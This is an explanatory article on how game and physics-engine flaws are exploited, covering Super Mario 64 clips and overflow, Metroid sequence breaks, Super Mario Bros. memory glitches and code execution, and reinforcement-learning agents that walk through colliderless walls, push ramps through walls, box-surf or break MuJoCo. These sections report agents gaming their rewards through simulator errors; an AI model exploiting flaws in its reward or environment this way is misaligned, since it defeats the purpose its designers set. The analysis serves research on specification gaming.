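Super Mario 64 also has seams that block movement. Where floor triangles don't quite meet, the collision zone of a ceiling underneath can extend up through the gap and act as an invisible wall, often just one unit thick. According to Ukikipedia, whether Mario hits it depends on his exact position and speed.

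The remake for the handheld Nintendo DS has a seam that lets the player through, as TASVideos explains in the notes to a tool-assisted run by six players. To detect a surface, the game casts a ray, an imaginary line, and checks whether it hits a triangle. Imprecise corner coordinates leave small gaps between triangles, so the programmers gave each triangle a margin 2 units wide that normally covers the gap. But the check excludes the end point of the ray. If the ray ends in the gap, exactly in the plane of both triangles, the game detects nothing.

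Positions in the game are multiples of 1/64 of a unit, and Mario has to be in exactly the right one to clip, which means to move into or through geometry that should be solid. Only one position works for the first clip in the run, and one of the players wrote a program to search for inputs that reach it.

Mario must also move at least 50 units in the frame, because the game checks for any collision within 50 units of the centre of his body. His best long jump covers 54. Yoshi, another playable character, covers only 48, so he can't long jump through walls, though he can fall through floors once he has dropped far enough to build up speed. The clip needs both a seam and a high speed, which helps explain why players found it only in 2021, about 17 years after the game came out.

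### Ejection to the wrong side

Even when the code detects an overlap, it can push the body out the wrong way. If an engine always uses the shortest way out and keeps no record of where the body came from, it will push the body out the far side of the wall in the tunnelling example once the body's centre has passed the wall's centre. A body that starts right against the wall reaches that point after moving (d + w)/2, half the distance that tunnelling requires.

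For the 0.4-metre body and the 0.2-metre wall, the threshold speed falls from 36 to 18 metres a second. At 20 metres a second, the body is too slow to tunnel, but the engine pushes it through if it starts within about 3 centimetres of the wall.

Some games use a fixed direction instead. In Super Mario 64, a floor always lifts Mario if he is in the part of its zone below the surface. This lets him climb stairs, since a step forward puts his feet slightly inside the next stair and the game raises him onto it. The same rule also lifts him onto a floor he has reached from underneath. When Mario is in water, ceilings move him down, and speedrunners use this too.

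The same kind of error lets Mario pass through a wall in Super Mario Bros. and reach the broken level known as the Minus World. It may also have helped agents in simulated hide-and-seek push a ramp through a wall.

### How floors repeat in Super Mario 64

A computer stores each number in a fixed amount of memory. Overflow occurs when a number is too large for that space, so its top digits are lost and the remainder can look like an ordinary value.

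Super Mario 64 stores Mario's position as a floating-point number, a format with a very large range. When the code looks for a floor under him or a ceiling over him, it first converts the position to a signed 16-bit integer, which can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. Super Mario 64 Source's *surface_collision.c File Reference*, the documentation of code that fans reconstructed from the finished game, notes the conversion in both searches. Leaving fractions aside, a coordinate x becomes

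((x + 32,768) mod 65,536) − 32,768,

where "mod" means the remainder after division.

The programmers had good reason to think 16 bits would be enough. Super Mario 64 Source's *surface_collision.h File Reference* puts the level boundary at 8,192 units from the centre, a quarter of what the integer can hold.

If Mario reaches 70,000 along one axis, the conversion gives 4,464, which is inside the level, so the code finds the floor at 4,464 and lets him stand on it. Floors therefore repeat every 65,536 units, and players call the copies parallel universes. At 40,000, the example in Ukikipedia's *Parallel Universe*, the conversion gives −25,536, which is outside the level boundary, so there is no floor. The copies are separated by areas with no floor and cover at most a sixteenth of the horizontal plane.

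Walls and objects don't repeat, because the code checks for them using Mario's full floating-point position, so a copy of a level has floors but no walls. Mario can leave the real level, change his position relative to it while among the copies, and return on the other side of something that should have stopped him.

To get there, Mario must move about 262,144 units in a single frame, because each of the frame's four quarter steps has to end on a floor and so must carry him about 65,536 units. For comparison, the long jump in the DS remake covers 54 units. Nintendo capped Mario's forward speed, but players found ways to build up speed backwards, mainly by repeating a backwards long jump.

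Other overflows make it harder to reach the copies. To work out how far Mario tilts as he walks, the code multiplies his speed by 16,384 and converts the result to an integer. At a speed of 131,072, the product reaches 2³¹, which is too large to convert, and the original console can crash. Reaching the copies takes twice that speed. The console also crashes if the game's camera follows Mario into a copy.

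Height also overflows. The code uses Mario's converted height to find a floor, but his true height to calculate how that floor affects him. If he drops far enough below the level, the code finds a floor above him in the real level and lifts him tens of thousands of units onto it. Players call this an overflow jump. According to TASVideos, it can quickly take Mario to arbitrary places in the map once he has enough speed.

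A modern game that uses larger integers would avoid this error, but large worlds still lose precision because floating-point numbers get further apart as they grow. Box2D recommends keeping worlds under about 16 kilometres for this reason. At that distance from the centre, ordinary floating-point positions are about a millimetre apart.

### From a gap in a wall to a sequence break

Many games unlock their areas in a fixed order. A door may open only for a player who has collected enough stars, or a ledge may be too high for a player who lacks some ability. A sequence break happens when a player reaches part of a game without first completing the steps meant to come before it.

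Clipping produces sequence breaks because games usually check a requirement in one place. In the DS remake of Super Mario 64, the game checks the star requirement at the door. The loading zone behind the door brings up the next room when the player touches it, even if the door hasn't opened. In the tool-assisted run, Mario clips out of the level, lands on a narrow seam between two areas and jumps into the loading zone from behind. He uses this or a similar method to get past the locked front door, a one-star door and an eight-star door. Near the end, he uses another clip to reach a spot outside the level that warps him past a check for 80 stars. He finishes the game with no stars, two and a half minutes faster than the previous record of this kind.

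The term "sequence breaking" comes from Metroid Prime (2002), a game in which the player explores a planet and gains new abilities. The designers meant players to beat a boss called Thardus before collecting two upgrades, the Ice Beam and the Gravity Suit. Beating Thardus earns the Spider Ball, which lets the player roll up magnetic tracks, and one of these tracks leads towards the Ice Beam. On 18 January 2003, a player named Steven Banks collected both upgrades without fighting Thardus. He posted the discovery on the GameFAQs message board under the title "Gravity Suit and Ice Beam before Thardus", and the term came out of that discussion.

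Metroid2002's *Ice Beam Before Thardus* gives two ways up the track. The first is a triple bomb jump, in which the player curls into a ball and uses the blasts from carefully timed bombs to rise to the tunnel at the top. The second, which the page calls far easier, is to jump while pressing against the track. The character sticks to it in mid-air and can jump again.

The designers assumed that players couldn't climb the track without the Spider Ball, and so couldn't reach the Ice Beam without beating Thardus. The code never checked whether the player had beaten him, so players who found another way up could reach the Ice Beam before beating him.

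Players later made similar breaks in Metroid Prime by clipping through walls, which neither of these methods involves. They learned to crawl along the outside of rooms, in spaces they called Secret Worlds. *Ice Beam Before Flaahgra* credits two players, BoostR and Flamy, with the work that led to getting the Ice Beam before an even earlier boss. Players also discovered that if a door needed a special weapon on one side but was blue on the other, someone who had gone round the outside could open it from the blue side with the starting weapon.

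It is uncertain how firmly the designers held the assumption. Metroid2002 points out that Thardus is especially weak to the Plasma Beam, a weapon the player shouldn't have by then. A designer may have planned for players arriving out of order, or the weakness may follow from a general rule. Fandom's *Sequence Breaking* says the developers seem to have known about many such routes in the series. Some of these routes may therefore not be exploits.

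### An agent that learned to walk through a wall

Players find these gaps by looking for them. Bergdahl, Gordillo and colleagues at SEED, a research group at Electronic Arts, studied whether an agent would find one while only trying to reach a goal (*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). They wanted to improve the automatic testing of first-person shooters.

Studios often test levels with scripted characters that follow a navigation mesh, a map of walkable ground prepared in advance. These characters take the shortest path on the map, so they never try anything the map leaves out. Bergdahl and colleagues gave their agents the controls of a gamepad instead of a navigation mesh. The agents could move forwards and backwards, turn, step sideways and jump.

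The team built four small levels, or sandboxes.

| Sandbox | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Exploit | Goals to reach, and one wall with no collider |
| Stuck Player | A similar level with five areas that trap anyone who enters |
| Navigation | Goals that require jumping and climbing |
| Dynamic Navigation | The same level with four moving platforms |

The agent received its position relative to the goal, its speed and direction, a few facts such as whether it was touching the ground, and readings from 12 rays that detected what lay in various directions. It got a small reward for moving towards the goal and an equal penalty for moving away. The learning algorithm was Proximal Policy Optimization, a common method in reinforcement learning, with the same settings in every sandbox. The agent always began in the same place, so it could reach other parts of the level only through its own movement.

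Heat maps of the Exploit sandbox show how often agents visited each part of the level. The scripted character took the long way round and never used the gap. After 5 million steps of training, the learning agents had spread fairly evenly over the level. By the end of training, they were walking through the wall on a nearly optimal path to the goals.

The reward helps to explain this. If the reward is proportional to the distance gained or lost, steps towards and away from a goal cancel out, and every route to that goal earns the same total before discounting. Discounting favours the direct route, as it did in the grid with the missing wall cell, and the direct route leaves more time for the next goal. The agent also avoids the negative reward for moving away from the goal to go round a wall.

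The agent may not have detected a wall at all. Rays in game engines normally detect colliders and ignore graphics, so this wall, which had no collider, would have been empty space to the agent. Bergdahl and colleagues don't discuss this, but they argue that an agent's ignorance of how people are meant to play is useful in testing. Not knowing that a wall is there is an extreme case of that ignorance.

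For the Stuck Player sandbox, the team plotted where each agent was when its time ran out. The points formed clusters that made all five traps easy to see on the map. This may be the more practical result, because players often get stuck in places where designers never expected them to go, and navigation meshes rarely cover those places. The agent also doesn't have to gain anything from the flaw, since it only has to wander in and get stuck.

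The two navigation sandboxes tested whether training time could stand in for difficulty.

| Sandbox | Frames to reach 50% of maximum reward | Frames to reach 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit | 70.8 million | 88.2 million |
| Navigation | 197.4 million | 298.8 million |
| Dynamic Navigation | 224.1 million | 342.0 million |

Harder levels took longer to learn, as the team expected. In Dynamic Navigation, agents didn't reach the goal that required jumps onto two thin ledges until the end of training. Three levels are too few to show that the measure would match how hard people find a game.

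The system's main attraction for a studio is speed. It performed about 30,000 actions a second on a handful of machines, which Bergdahl and colleagues equate to 3,000 human players making 10 actions a second each. But a human tester needs far fewer actions to notice that something looks wrong, and the study didn't measure how long people would take to find the same flaws.

The researchers had also planted the flaws, and the wall they left open lay between the agent and its goals. An agent trained this way has no reason to keep using a gap that leads nowhere useful, so maps from early in training, when agents still wander, probably show such gaps better than the final maps. A much simpler check, listing every visible wall without a collider, could have found this flaw. That check would miss seams, bad pushes and overflow, where every surface is present and the error appears only at certain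 positions and speeds. The sandboxes contained none of those by design, so the study doesn't show whether the method would find them. Agents do use map flaws that nobody planted, as GPT-6 Astra did in World of Warcraft.

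## Errors in simulated physics

After a game detects that two bodies are touching, its physics engine calculates how they will move. The engine uses approximate arithmetic, and the errors can give a body speed or energy that no motor or push supplied. If an agent is rewarded for speed, height or escape, training will favour any movement that gains speed or energy from these errors.

### How a time step can add energy

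A real spring pulls all the time, and its pull changes as it moves. A physics engine calculates the pull once, treats it as constant for a short time Δt, and then calculates it again. The simplest version of this is the explicit Euler method. Take a weight on a frictionless spring, with position x, velocity v and angular frequency ω, which measures how fast the weight swings back and forth. The spring accelerates the weight by −ω²x, so one step gives

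x′ = x + vΔt

v′ = v − ω²xΔt.

The energy per kilogram is E = ½(v² + ω²x²), and in nature it would stay the same. But putting in the new position and velocity gives

E′ = (1 + ω²Δt²)E.

Every step of the Euler method adds energy, wherever the weight is in its swing. On a graph of velocity against position, the true motion is a closed loop. Each step follows a straight line tangent to the loop, so it always ends slightly outside.

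With ω = 10 and Δt = 0.01, the factor is 1.01 per step. The energy is about 2.7 times larger after 100 steps, or one second of simulated time, and about 21,000 times larger after ten seconds.

The error also grows with the square of ω, so it is much larger for fast motions than for slow ones. At ω = 100, with the same time step, the energy doubles at every step.

This helps explain some creatures that Karl Sims, a computer graphics researcher, evolved in 1994. They were made of jointed blocks, and Sims kept and bred the ones that moved best. Lehman and colleagues recount in their collection that his simulator used Euler's method, which worked well at ordinary speeds. But some of the swimmers evolved to twitch small body parts very quickly, and the accumulated errors drove them through the water at unrealistic speeds. The formula applies to springs, so it can't predict how fast the swimmers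 went. But evolution could change how fast they moved their parts, even though the time step was beyond its control.

### How contacts add energy

Some engines treat a contact as a very stiff spring, which pushes harder the deeper two bodies overlap. Suppose a 1-kilogram ball is falling at 5 metres a second and is just above the floor at one check. At the next check, 0.01 seconds later, it is 5 centimetres inside the floor and still moving at full speed, because the engine hasn't yet applied any force. If the contact spring has a stiffness of 100,000 newtons per metre, that overlap stores 125 joules, in addition to the 12.5 joules of kinetic energy the ball already had. Even without further errors, the engine will throw the ball out at about 16.6 metres a second, more than three times its incoming speed.

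This is the same Euler error. For a contact spring, ω² is the stiffness divided by the mass, which is 100,000 here. The factor 1 + ω²Δt² is therefore 11, so the ball leaves with 11 times its original energy.

Other engines calculate the forces that would keep the bodies apart. This is harder when several contacts affect each other. A ramp in a corner presses on the floor and two walls, and the force needed at each contact depends on the forces at the others. The engine usually starts with an estimate, improves it a limited number of times and stops with a small error remaining. If something keeps pushing a body against a wall, the body may therefore sink too far into it, and the engine may then push it out on the wrong side.

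According to Lehman and colleagues, some of the creatures Sims bred for jumping also exploited a contact error by knocking the corners of two body parts together, which threw the creatures into the air. Sims repaired the faults, and the creatures then evolved other ways to move.

### OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment

*Emergent Tool Use from Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes an OpenAI experiment that tested whether competition alone would teach agents to use tools. The paper appeared at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2020. Two teams of agents played hide-and-seek in a world simulated with MuJoCo, a physics engine that many reinforcement learning researchers use.

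Each game had one to three hiders, one to three seekers, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps, with walls and rooms in random places. The agents were spheres that could push themselves in any horizontal direction, turn, grab the nearest object in front of them and lock objects in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. An agent could see anything in a 135-degree cone in front of it unless something blocked the view, and it had 30 range sensors around its body.

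A game lasted 240 steps. During the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and nobody earned a reward. After that, the hiders received 1 if all of them were out of sight and −1 if a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. No reward depended on using a box or a ramp. The agents learned by playing against each other, with the same algorithm that Bergdahl and colleagues later used to test game levels.

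Six strategies appeared in turn, each in response to the one before.

| Strategy | Team | Episodes of training |
|---|---|---|
| Running away and chasing | Both | From early on |
| Building forts from boxes and locking them | Hiders | About 25 million |
| Using ramps to jump into the forts | Seekers | About 100 million |
| Taking the ramps to the edge and locking them | Hiders | About 110 million |
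| Riding on boxes, or "box surfing" | Seekers | About 380 million |
| Locking all the boxes before building | Hiders | About 458 million |

The last figure comes from Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, which puts box surfing slightly later, at almost 390 million games. The others come from Baker and colleagues, who also give a different number for the fourth strategy: 132.3 million episodes, over 34 hours of training with their default model. The order in which the strategies appeared is more certain than the exact counts.

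The researchers expected the fourth strategy to be the last because the seekers seemed to have no tools left. The seekers then brought a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp, stepped onto the box and rode it to the hiders' fort. Bowen Baker told Quanta Magazine that the researchers were "definitely surprised."

The hiders' response only partly worked. Their reward kept falling even after they learned to lock every box, probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock them all.

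The surroundings also affected which strategies appeared. When Baker and colleagues removed the walls but left everything else random, training produced only four of the six stages. With one player on each team and no walls, it produced two. Box surfing therefore never developed in the worlds without walls, although nothing suggests that the rules of movement were different there. A flaw can go unused in a simple test world because the agents don't need it.

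### Running away, and ramps that went through walls

In the early builds, where the play area had no edges, hiders could retreat forever behind a wall. Accounts differ on how much this mattered. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win, but Packt Hub, a technology news site that summarised OpenAI's findings in 2019, reports that hiders learned to run endlessly with a box "in rare cases". Both could be true if hiders seldom learned the trick but couldn't lose once they had.

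Along with the boundary walls, the developers added a penalty of 10 points for any agent that went outside a square 18 metres across. At each step, a hider scores 1 if it stays hidden and −1 if it is seen, a difference of 2 points. If the penalty applies at every step outside, as the description suggests, it is five times the most a hider can gain by leaving.

Baker and colleagues list the presence of outer walls among the things they varied at random, so in some games the penalty may have been all that kept the agents in. It was therefore probably more than an extra backup in case agents got past the walls, which is what Dharna and colleagues presume. The penalty also left part of the trick intact, since in the simplest worlds without walls the hiders still ran away behind boxes that they carried as shields.

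The hiders then used the outer walls to put the ramps out of the seekers' reach. If a hider pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, the ramp went through the wall. Quanta Magazine describes the simulator as preventing impossibilities such as agents walking through walls, but it didn't always stop ramps from passing through them.

The seekers, too, had a trick, which was to launch themselves upwards by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle, according to Packt Hub. Nobody gives the forces involved, but an engine could cause this by pushing the ramp out of the wall too hard, as in the example of the ball.

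Removing a ramp hurt the seekers more than locking it, because they could still use a locked ramp, which is how they got onto their boxes. The penalty for leaving the area applied only to agents. In a simpler version of the game with one fixed room, Baker and colleagues also penalised agents for taking an object outside.

### Why box surfing was not an arithmetic error

When a person standing on a crate pushes it forward with their feet, the crate pushes them back just as hard. The two forces cancel for the person and crate together, so they can't glide across a room. The hide-and-seek agents' movement action instead applied a force directly to the agent's body, even when it wasn't touching the ground, and nothing received an opposite push. An agent standing on a box could therefore hold on to it and drag it along.

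Dharna and colleagues call box surfing a bug in the physics simulator, but MuJoCo seems to have calculated the motion correctly from the force it received. The fault was in the movement rule that the environment's developers chose. Smaller time steps would not affect box surfing, but they would probably make it harder to force a ramp through a wall.

Researchers can test strange behaviour by running it again with a much smaller time step and comparing the speeds and energies. Exact paths are less useful to compare because small differences in the motion of a bouncing, tumbling body soon grow large. If the agent's advantage disappears with the smaller step, it probably came from the approximation. If it stays, the agent is doing something that the simulated laws allow, and the researchers have to decide whether they meant to allow it.

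Baker and colleagues count box surfing as one of six stages of increasingly skilled tool use, but in their discussion they list it with the "small inaccuracies" that future environments should avoid. The last two stages both depend on the movement rule, so they are weaker evidence than the first four that competition leads to skills people would recognise. They still show that each team adapted to what the other was doing.

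In one of the team's variants, the hiders found an unexpected strategy that didn't rely on a physics error. Three hiders had to protect 50 pieces of food from two seekers, and the developers expected them to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders used the preparation phase, when the seekers couldn't move, to push them into a corner and wall them in with boxes. No rule prevented other players from moving the seekers during this phase.

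### A humanoid that glides on its hips

In a standard robotics task, a simulated humanoid has to move forward as fast as possible. The trial usually ends if its torso drops below a set height. This limit saves computing time and makes learning easier, because long thrashing on the ground would otherwise lower the value of the good steps before it.

Batra and colleagues told Dharna and colleagues that they removed the height limit to see what would happen. Their method collects many different ways of moving rather than a single best walk, and they sorted these by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. A value of 1 means that a foot never leaves the ground, and they had assumed that a value of zero for both feet was impossible. Without the limit, the humanoid fell over at once and learned to push itself along with its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air and scoring close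 to zero for both feet.

Dharna and colleagues call the humanoid's glide an exploit and compare it with a six-legged robot that flipped onto its back to avoid using its feet. But the humanoid does not seem to have exploited anything, because the researchers had removed the only rule against falling over and had asked for unusual ways of moving. The search showed that they were wrong about what a body without that limit could do. The formal definition of an exploit, which depends on what designers believe, would include the glide, and that is a reason not to apply the definition too literally. If the aim were a robot that walks, a glide that scored well would be an exploit, because it would defeat the purpose of the reward.

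Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar-looking case, a simulated walker that hooked its legs together and slid along the ground, but they count it as a use of simulator bugs. The walker and the humanoid look much alike on video, so watching them isn't enough to tell the cases apart. The distinction depends on whether the sliding came from a fault in the calculated forces or would also be possible with real friction and real motors. A test on a physical robot would show whether the humanoid's movement is possible in reality, though it would probably be expensive.

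### The cheetah that broke its simulator

HalfCheetah is a flat, two-legged figure in MuJoCo that earns reward mainly for forward speed. *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) used it to study how much an existing planning agent would improve if software, instead of a human expert, chose its settings.

The planner first trains a group of neural networks to predict how the body will respond to each action. It then tries out many sequences of actions on these networks, carries out the start of the most promising one in MuJoCo, and plans again from the new position. Data from each trial help train the networks for the next. The tuning software tried different values for settings such as how far ahead to plan and how fast the networks learn, and favoured those with the highest average reward over the three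 most recent trials. A full run had 300 trials of 1,000 steps each.

With tuned settings, a simulated cheetah stopped running and turned cartwheels instead. Lambert, Zhang and colleagues (2021) explain in *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* that it had learned to turn a stumble into a cartwheel. It chained cartwheels together and built up so much speed that the simulation became unstable. The physics simulator, MuJoCo, then logged a warning that an acceleration was infinite, huge or not a number.

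The planner searched for fast movements, and the tuning software searched for planners that found them. Nothing in either search discouraged speeds at which the physics stopped working. The prediction networks were used only to choose actions, and the cheetah's movements broke the hand-written simulator, so this differs from cases in which an agent exploits the errors of a learned simulator.

The cartwheel is an odd way for a cheetah to travel, but the task allows it, and the engine may have simulated it well at moderate speeds. Once numbers overflow, though, the score no longer measures movement. Zhang and colleagues mark the points on their chart where this began, so readers can at least discount the scores after them.

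Lambert and colleagues took the result as a sign that existing algorithms had unused potential and that the field needed new tests. The second conclusion is safer, because although tuning clearly made the planner better at earning reward, a broken simulation can't show how much better it had become at controlling a body.

Lambert returned to the case in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation*, where he calls it over-optimisation, in which an odd feature of a simulator leads to powerful behaviour. He adds that the difference between simulation and reality prevents some of the worst exploits in robotics. A real robot can't collect energy from rounding errors, so a policy that has learned to depend on them may be useless on the robot.

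### What each repair leaves open

Smaller time steps reduce the Euler error without removing it. For the spring with ω = 10, halving the step to 0.005 seconds cuts the energy after one second from 2.7 times the original to 1.65 times. A step of 0.001 seconds reduces it to 1.11 times, but requires ten times as much calculation as the 0.01-second step. That is a lot of extra calculation for experiments on the scale of hide-and-seek, which took 31.7 billion frames to reach the fourth strategy.

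A change in the order of the calculation does more for the spring and costs nothing. In the semi-implicit Euler method, the engine updates the velocity first and then uses the new velocity to update the position:

v′ = v − ω²xΔt

x′ = x + v′Δt.

The energy now rises and falls but doesn't keep growing. With ω = 10 and Δt = 0.01, it stays within about 5 per cent of a constant value. Many game engines use this method for that reason. But it also fails if the motion is too fast for the time step, and for a spring the limit is ωΔt = 2. An agent that keeps gaining speed, or drives its joints hard enough, may still make the method fail.

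Better contact solvers, which compute contact forces more precisely, should make it harder to push a ramp through a wall. But they still leave some error within their tolerance, and an agent can try millions of angles to find one that exploits it. They also wouldn't prevent box surfing or the hip glide, where the contacts may be correct.

Boundaries have a similar weakness, because a physics engine can miscalculate an object's contact with a wall. A designer who only wants to keep objects inside an area can instead check their positions and put back any that leave. This method doesn't depend on contact forces, but an agent might find a way to exploit being put back.

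A penalty leaves the physics unchanged but makes exploiting an error less rewarding. The food game gives some evidence of how well this works. In that game, Baker and colleagues tried different penalties for hiders who went too close to the outer wall, where they were trapping the seekers.

| Penalty near the wall | Training before the trap appeared |
|---|---|
| None | 35 billion samples |
| After the preparation phase only | 70 billion samples |
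| Throughout the game | 140 billion samples |

The penalty slowed the discovery but never prevented it. With the strictest version, the hiders stayed near the centre and used a long box to push the seekers into the corner.

To prevent box surfing, the engine would have to apply an equal and opposite force to whatever the agent is standing on, as happens when a person walks. Letting agents push themselves only when they are touching something wouldn't work, because a surfing agent is touching the box. With the opposite force added, a seeker might still learn to jerk a box along by suddenly shifting its weight, as people do on office chairs, but real physics allows that too.

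## Corrupted memory and arbitrary code execution

A console game keeps its current state in memory as a long row of bytes, each a number from 0 to 255. The same number can stand for Mario's position, the next level or an instruction for the processor, depending on which part of the program reads it. Some glitches make the program read the wrong byte. Others make the processor treat ordinary game data as instructions, and players who control that data can then make the game do almost anything.

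### One number, several meanings

The Lost Levels is the sequel to Super Mario Bros. released in Japan as Super Mario Bros. 2. It ran on the Famicom Disk System, a disk drive for the Famicom, as the NES is called in Japan. When a player has 96 coins, the game's coin counter holds the number 96, which is also the processor's instruction to end the current routine and return to the one that called it.

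The processor normally doesn't read the coin counter as an instruction, so the coincidence is harmless. But *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.818* (alexyweb, threecreepio and colleagues, 2025) describes a glitch that sends the processor into this part of memory, and one version of it requires exactly 96 coins.

Programs often treat bytes from 128 upwards as negative numbers, so a large count can be misread as a negative one. In Super Mario Bros., a player who collects 128 lives and then loses one gets an immediate game over. According to Super Mario Wiki's *List of Super Mario Bros. glitches*, the most likely reason is that the game misreads the number of lives in this way.

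### The Minus World

In *Super Mario Bros.*, three pipes at the end of level 1-2 let players skip ahead to Worlds 4, 3 and 2. A wall separates the pipes from the normal exit, and the designers meant players to reach them by running along the top of the level. According to Super Mario Wiki's *Minus World*, players can instead clip through the wall by jumping into the corner of a brick above the exit pipe. If Mario then enters the left or right pipe before the words "WELCOME TO WARP ZONE!" appear, he arrives in an underwater level labelled "World -1", whose exit leads back to its start.

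*the minus world explained v2.0* (doppelganger, 2024) traces the level to a variable that records which warp zone the player is in. The program sets this variable in two steps as the screen scrolls right. An invisible object near the wall changes it from 0 to 1. Further on, another object changes it to the proper value, 4, and prints the welcome message. In normal play, the player can't reach a pipe until both steps have happened, but the clip lets Mario reach one after only the first.

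When Mario goes down a pipe, the program uses only the last two binary digits of the variable to select a row in a table of destinations, and uses his position to select the column.

| Where the player is | Variable | Last two digits | Left pipe | Middle pipe | Right pipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1-2, after the message | 4 | 00 | World 4 | World 3 | World 2 |
| End of 4-2 | 5 | 01 | World 36 | World 5 | World 36 |
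| Secret area of 4-2 | 6 | 10 | World 8 | World 7 | World 6 |
| End of 1-2, before the message | 1 | 01 | World 36 | World 5 | World 36 |

The program also uses this table to print a number above each pipe, and picture number 36 is blank. The warp zone at the end of 4-2 has only a middle pipe, so the designers entered 36 for the left and right positions to leave them blank. With no pipes there, players couldn't use 36 as a destination. But 1-2 has all three pipes, and the left and right ones now lead to World 36. The screen shows the world number as a blank, followed by "-1".

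There is no World 36, but the program doesn't check. It looks the number up in a table with entries for eight worlds, reads past the end and gets 51. It then reads the byte 51 places past the start of another table, which is only 36 bytes long, and gets 1, the number of the underwater level that appears in the normal game as 2-2 and 7-2.

The endless loop has a similar cause. The level's data give the exit pipe a destination only for Worlds 2, 3 and 7. The field for the world number has three binary digits, so it couldn't hold 36. The program therefore finds no match and keeps the destination already in memory, which is the level Mario is in.

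Shigeru Miyamoto, who designed the game, has denied that the Minus World was deliberate, according to Axios' *The Super Mario "glitch" that started it all*. Nintendo removed some of the bricks in the arcade version to prevent the trick, but players found other ways past the wall. In the remake Super Mario All-Stars, the pipe leads to World 4, so reaching the pipe early no longer matters.

The effect of an early pipe depends on what happens to be in memory. The speedrunner Kosmic explains in GamesRadar+'s *Discovering new Super Mario Bros levels that have secretly been accessible* that the result is often dull, such as the level's usual exit. The Disk System version of Super Mario Bros. arranges its data differently, so the same trick leads to different levels. Players can finish these levels, and completing the third one ends the game (TASVideos, 2009).

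### From a crash to running code

In the Minus World, the processor still runs only the programmers' own instructions, though with the wrong numbers. Arbitrary code execution (ACE) makes a game run instructions that the player has written into its memory through play. The processor keeps track of the address of its next instruction and runs whatever it finds there. Players therefore have to fill part of the memory with numbers that work as instructions and make the processor jump there.

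The route to ACE in Super Mario Bros. began with an accidental crash in its sequel, The Lost Levels. On 13 March 2025, a casual player known as Luigi's Sidekick was playing on a Nintendo Switch when the game crashed in the final level, 8-4. The player posted the clip online, as GamesRadar+'s *Super Mario Bros 2 player crashes the game, casually posts the clip* recounts. About two weeks later, speedrunners noticed it and started looking for the cause.

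The game has a fixed number of slots for enemies and other moving objects. Bowser, the main villain, takes up two slots, and so does a long firebar, a rotating chain of fireballs. If one of them appears when only one slot is free, the program searches past the end of the list for another and writes a number to the first byte that contains zero. The first time, that byte is unused, so the game is unaffected. The next time, the search reaches a list of enemy types, where zero stands for a green Koopa Troopa, a kind of turtle. The program changes the Koopa's type to a number that no enemy has, such as 132.

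To move an enemy, the game looks up the address of the right routine in a list with one entry for each enemy type. For type 132, it reads past the end of the list, treats the bytes there as an address and jumps to it. That address is three bytes before where the game stores which buttons the players are pressing.

The bytes that record those buttons are the easiest part of memory to control. A controller has eight buttons and a byte has eight binary digits, so each combination of buttons makes a different number. Holding B and Select on the second controller makes 96, the "return" instruction, which keeps the game from crashing while the player prepares everything else. The player also has Mario throw two fireballs, because the game stores their horizontal positions as bytes. Mario then takes damage to change a timer that would otherwise stop the processor from reading the first controller.

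When everything is in place, the players press buttons that form an instruction to jump to the address given by the two fireballs. The fireballs' positions are 129 and 170, which give the address 170 × 256 + 129 = 43,649. That address is in the game's routine for touching the axe at the end of a castle, so the ending starts.

The first tool-assisted run to use the trick took 7 minutes 44.818 seconds. A later run, *FDS Super Mario Bros. 2 "game end glitch" in 07:44.668* by HappyLee, web2000 and colleagues (2026), was nine frames faster. The trick works only in the last level, so it saves just 10 to 15 seconds, according to GamesRadar+.

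### How the Minus World opened the original game

Super Mario Bros. contains the same faulty slot search. In April 2025, alexyweb and colleagues still thought the game was safe, because none of its levels put the right enemies together and the cartridge version would probably crash anyway. They were right about the levels Nintendo designed, but the first Minus World level in the Disk System version reads part of its enemy list from the game's program code, so it contains enemies that nobody placed there, including many Bowsers.

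threecreepio, who had worked on the Lost Levels method, spent much of 2025 trying to use them. The players' own account on TASVideos describes a long series of dead ends. Mario can't stomp enemies underwater, and they don't turn round when they collide, so it was hard to fill the slots at the right moment. Around Christmas, threecreepio, Kosmic and two others set up a group to work on the problem.

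While talking to Kosmic, threecreepio realised that one Goomba could fill the last slot needed if it walked the other way. After a player has beaten the game once, Buzzy Beetles replace all the Goombas. A Buzzy Beetle turns towards the player when it lands, and the one that replaces this Goomba falls from high up, so Mario could lure it towards Bowser.

There was no green Koopa to overwrite, so the program wrote instead to the byte that stores the player's state. The program uses this state to choose from a list of four routines, numbered 0 to 3, for actions such as standing, jumping and climbing. It ignores the state's top binary digit, so a state of 132 acts as 4, one past the end of the list. The bytes there send the processor to an address that belongs to the graphics chip instead of to memory.

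Reading from that address returns whatever the graphics chip is handling at that moment. This seemed useless until OnehundredthCoin, who had been studying the chip for an emulator, worked out that the result could be the height of a nearby Blooper, a squid-like enemy. The processor receives this number three times in a row and reads it as an instruction. The player can use Mario to influence the Blooper's height and so choose the instruction. OnehundredthCoin tried all 256 possible values and found about 20 that changed something potentially useful, and threecreepio checked what each change would do.

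The value 156 makes the game write the number 8 to an address that depends on whether the character is Mario or Luigi. For Luigi, the address is one byte later, in the middle of the code that moves power-ups. The altered code puts an extra byte on the stack, where the processor keeps the addresses it should return to when routines end. The next return uses the wrong pair of bytes and lands 22 bytes before the controller inputs.

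The player then resets the console, which leaves the altered code in place, starts level 3-1 and hits a block that contains a power-up. When the power-up has fully emerged, the processor starts running ordinary game variables as instructions, and it must run them without crashing to reach the controllers. The player uses 3-1 because one of these variables is a harmless 3 there, whereas the mountain backdrop in 1-1 sets it to 2, an instruction that freezes the processor.

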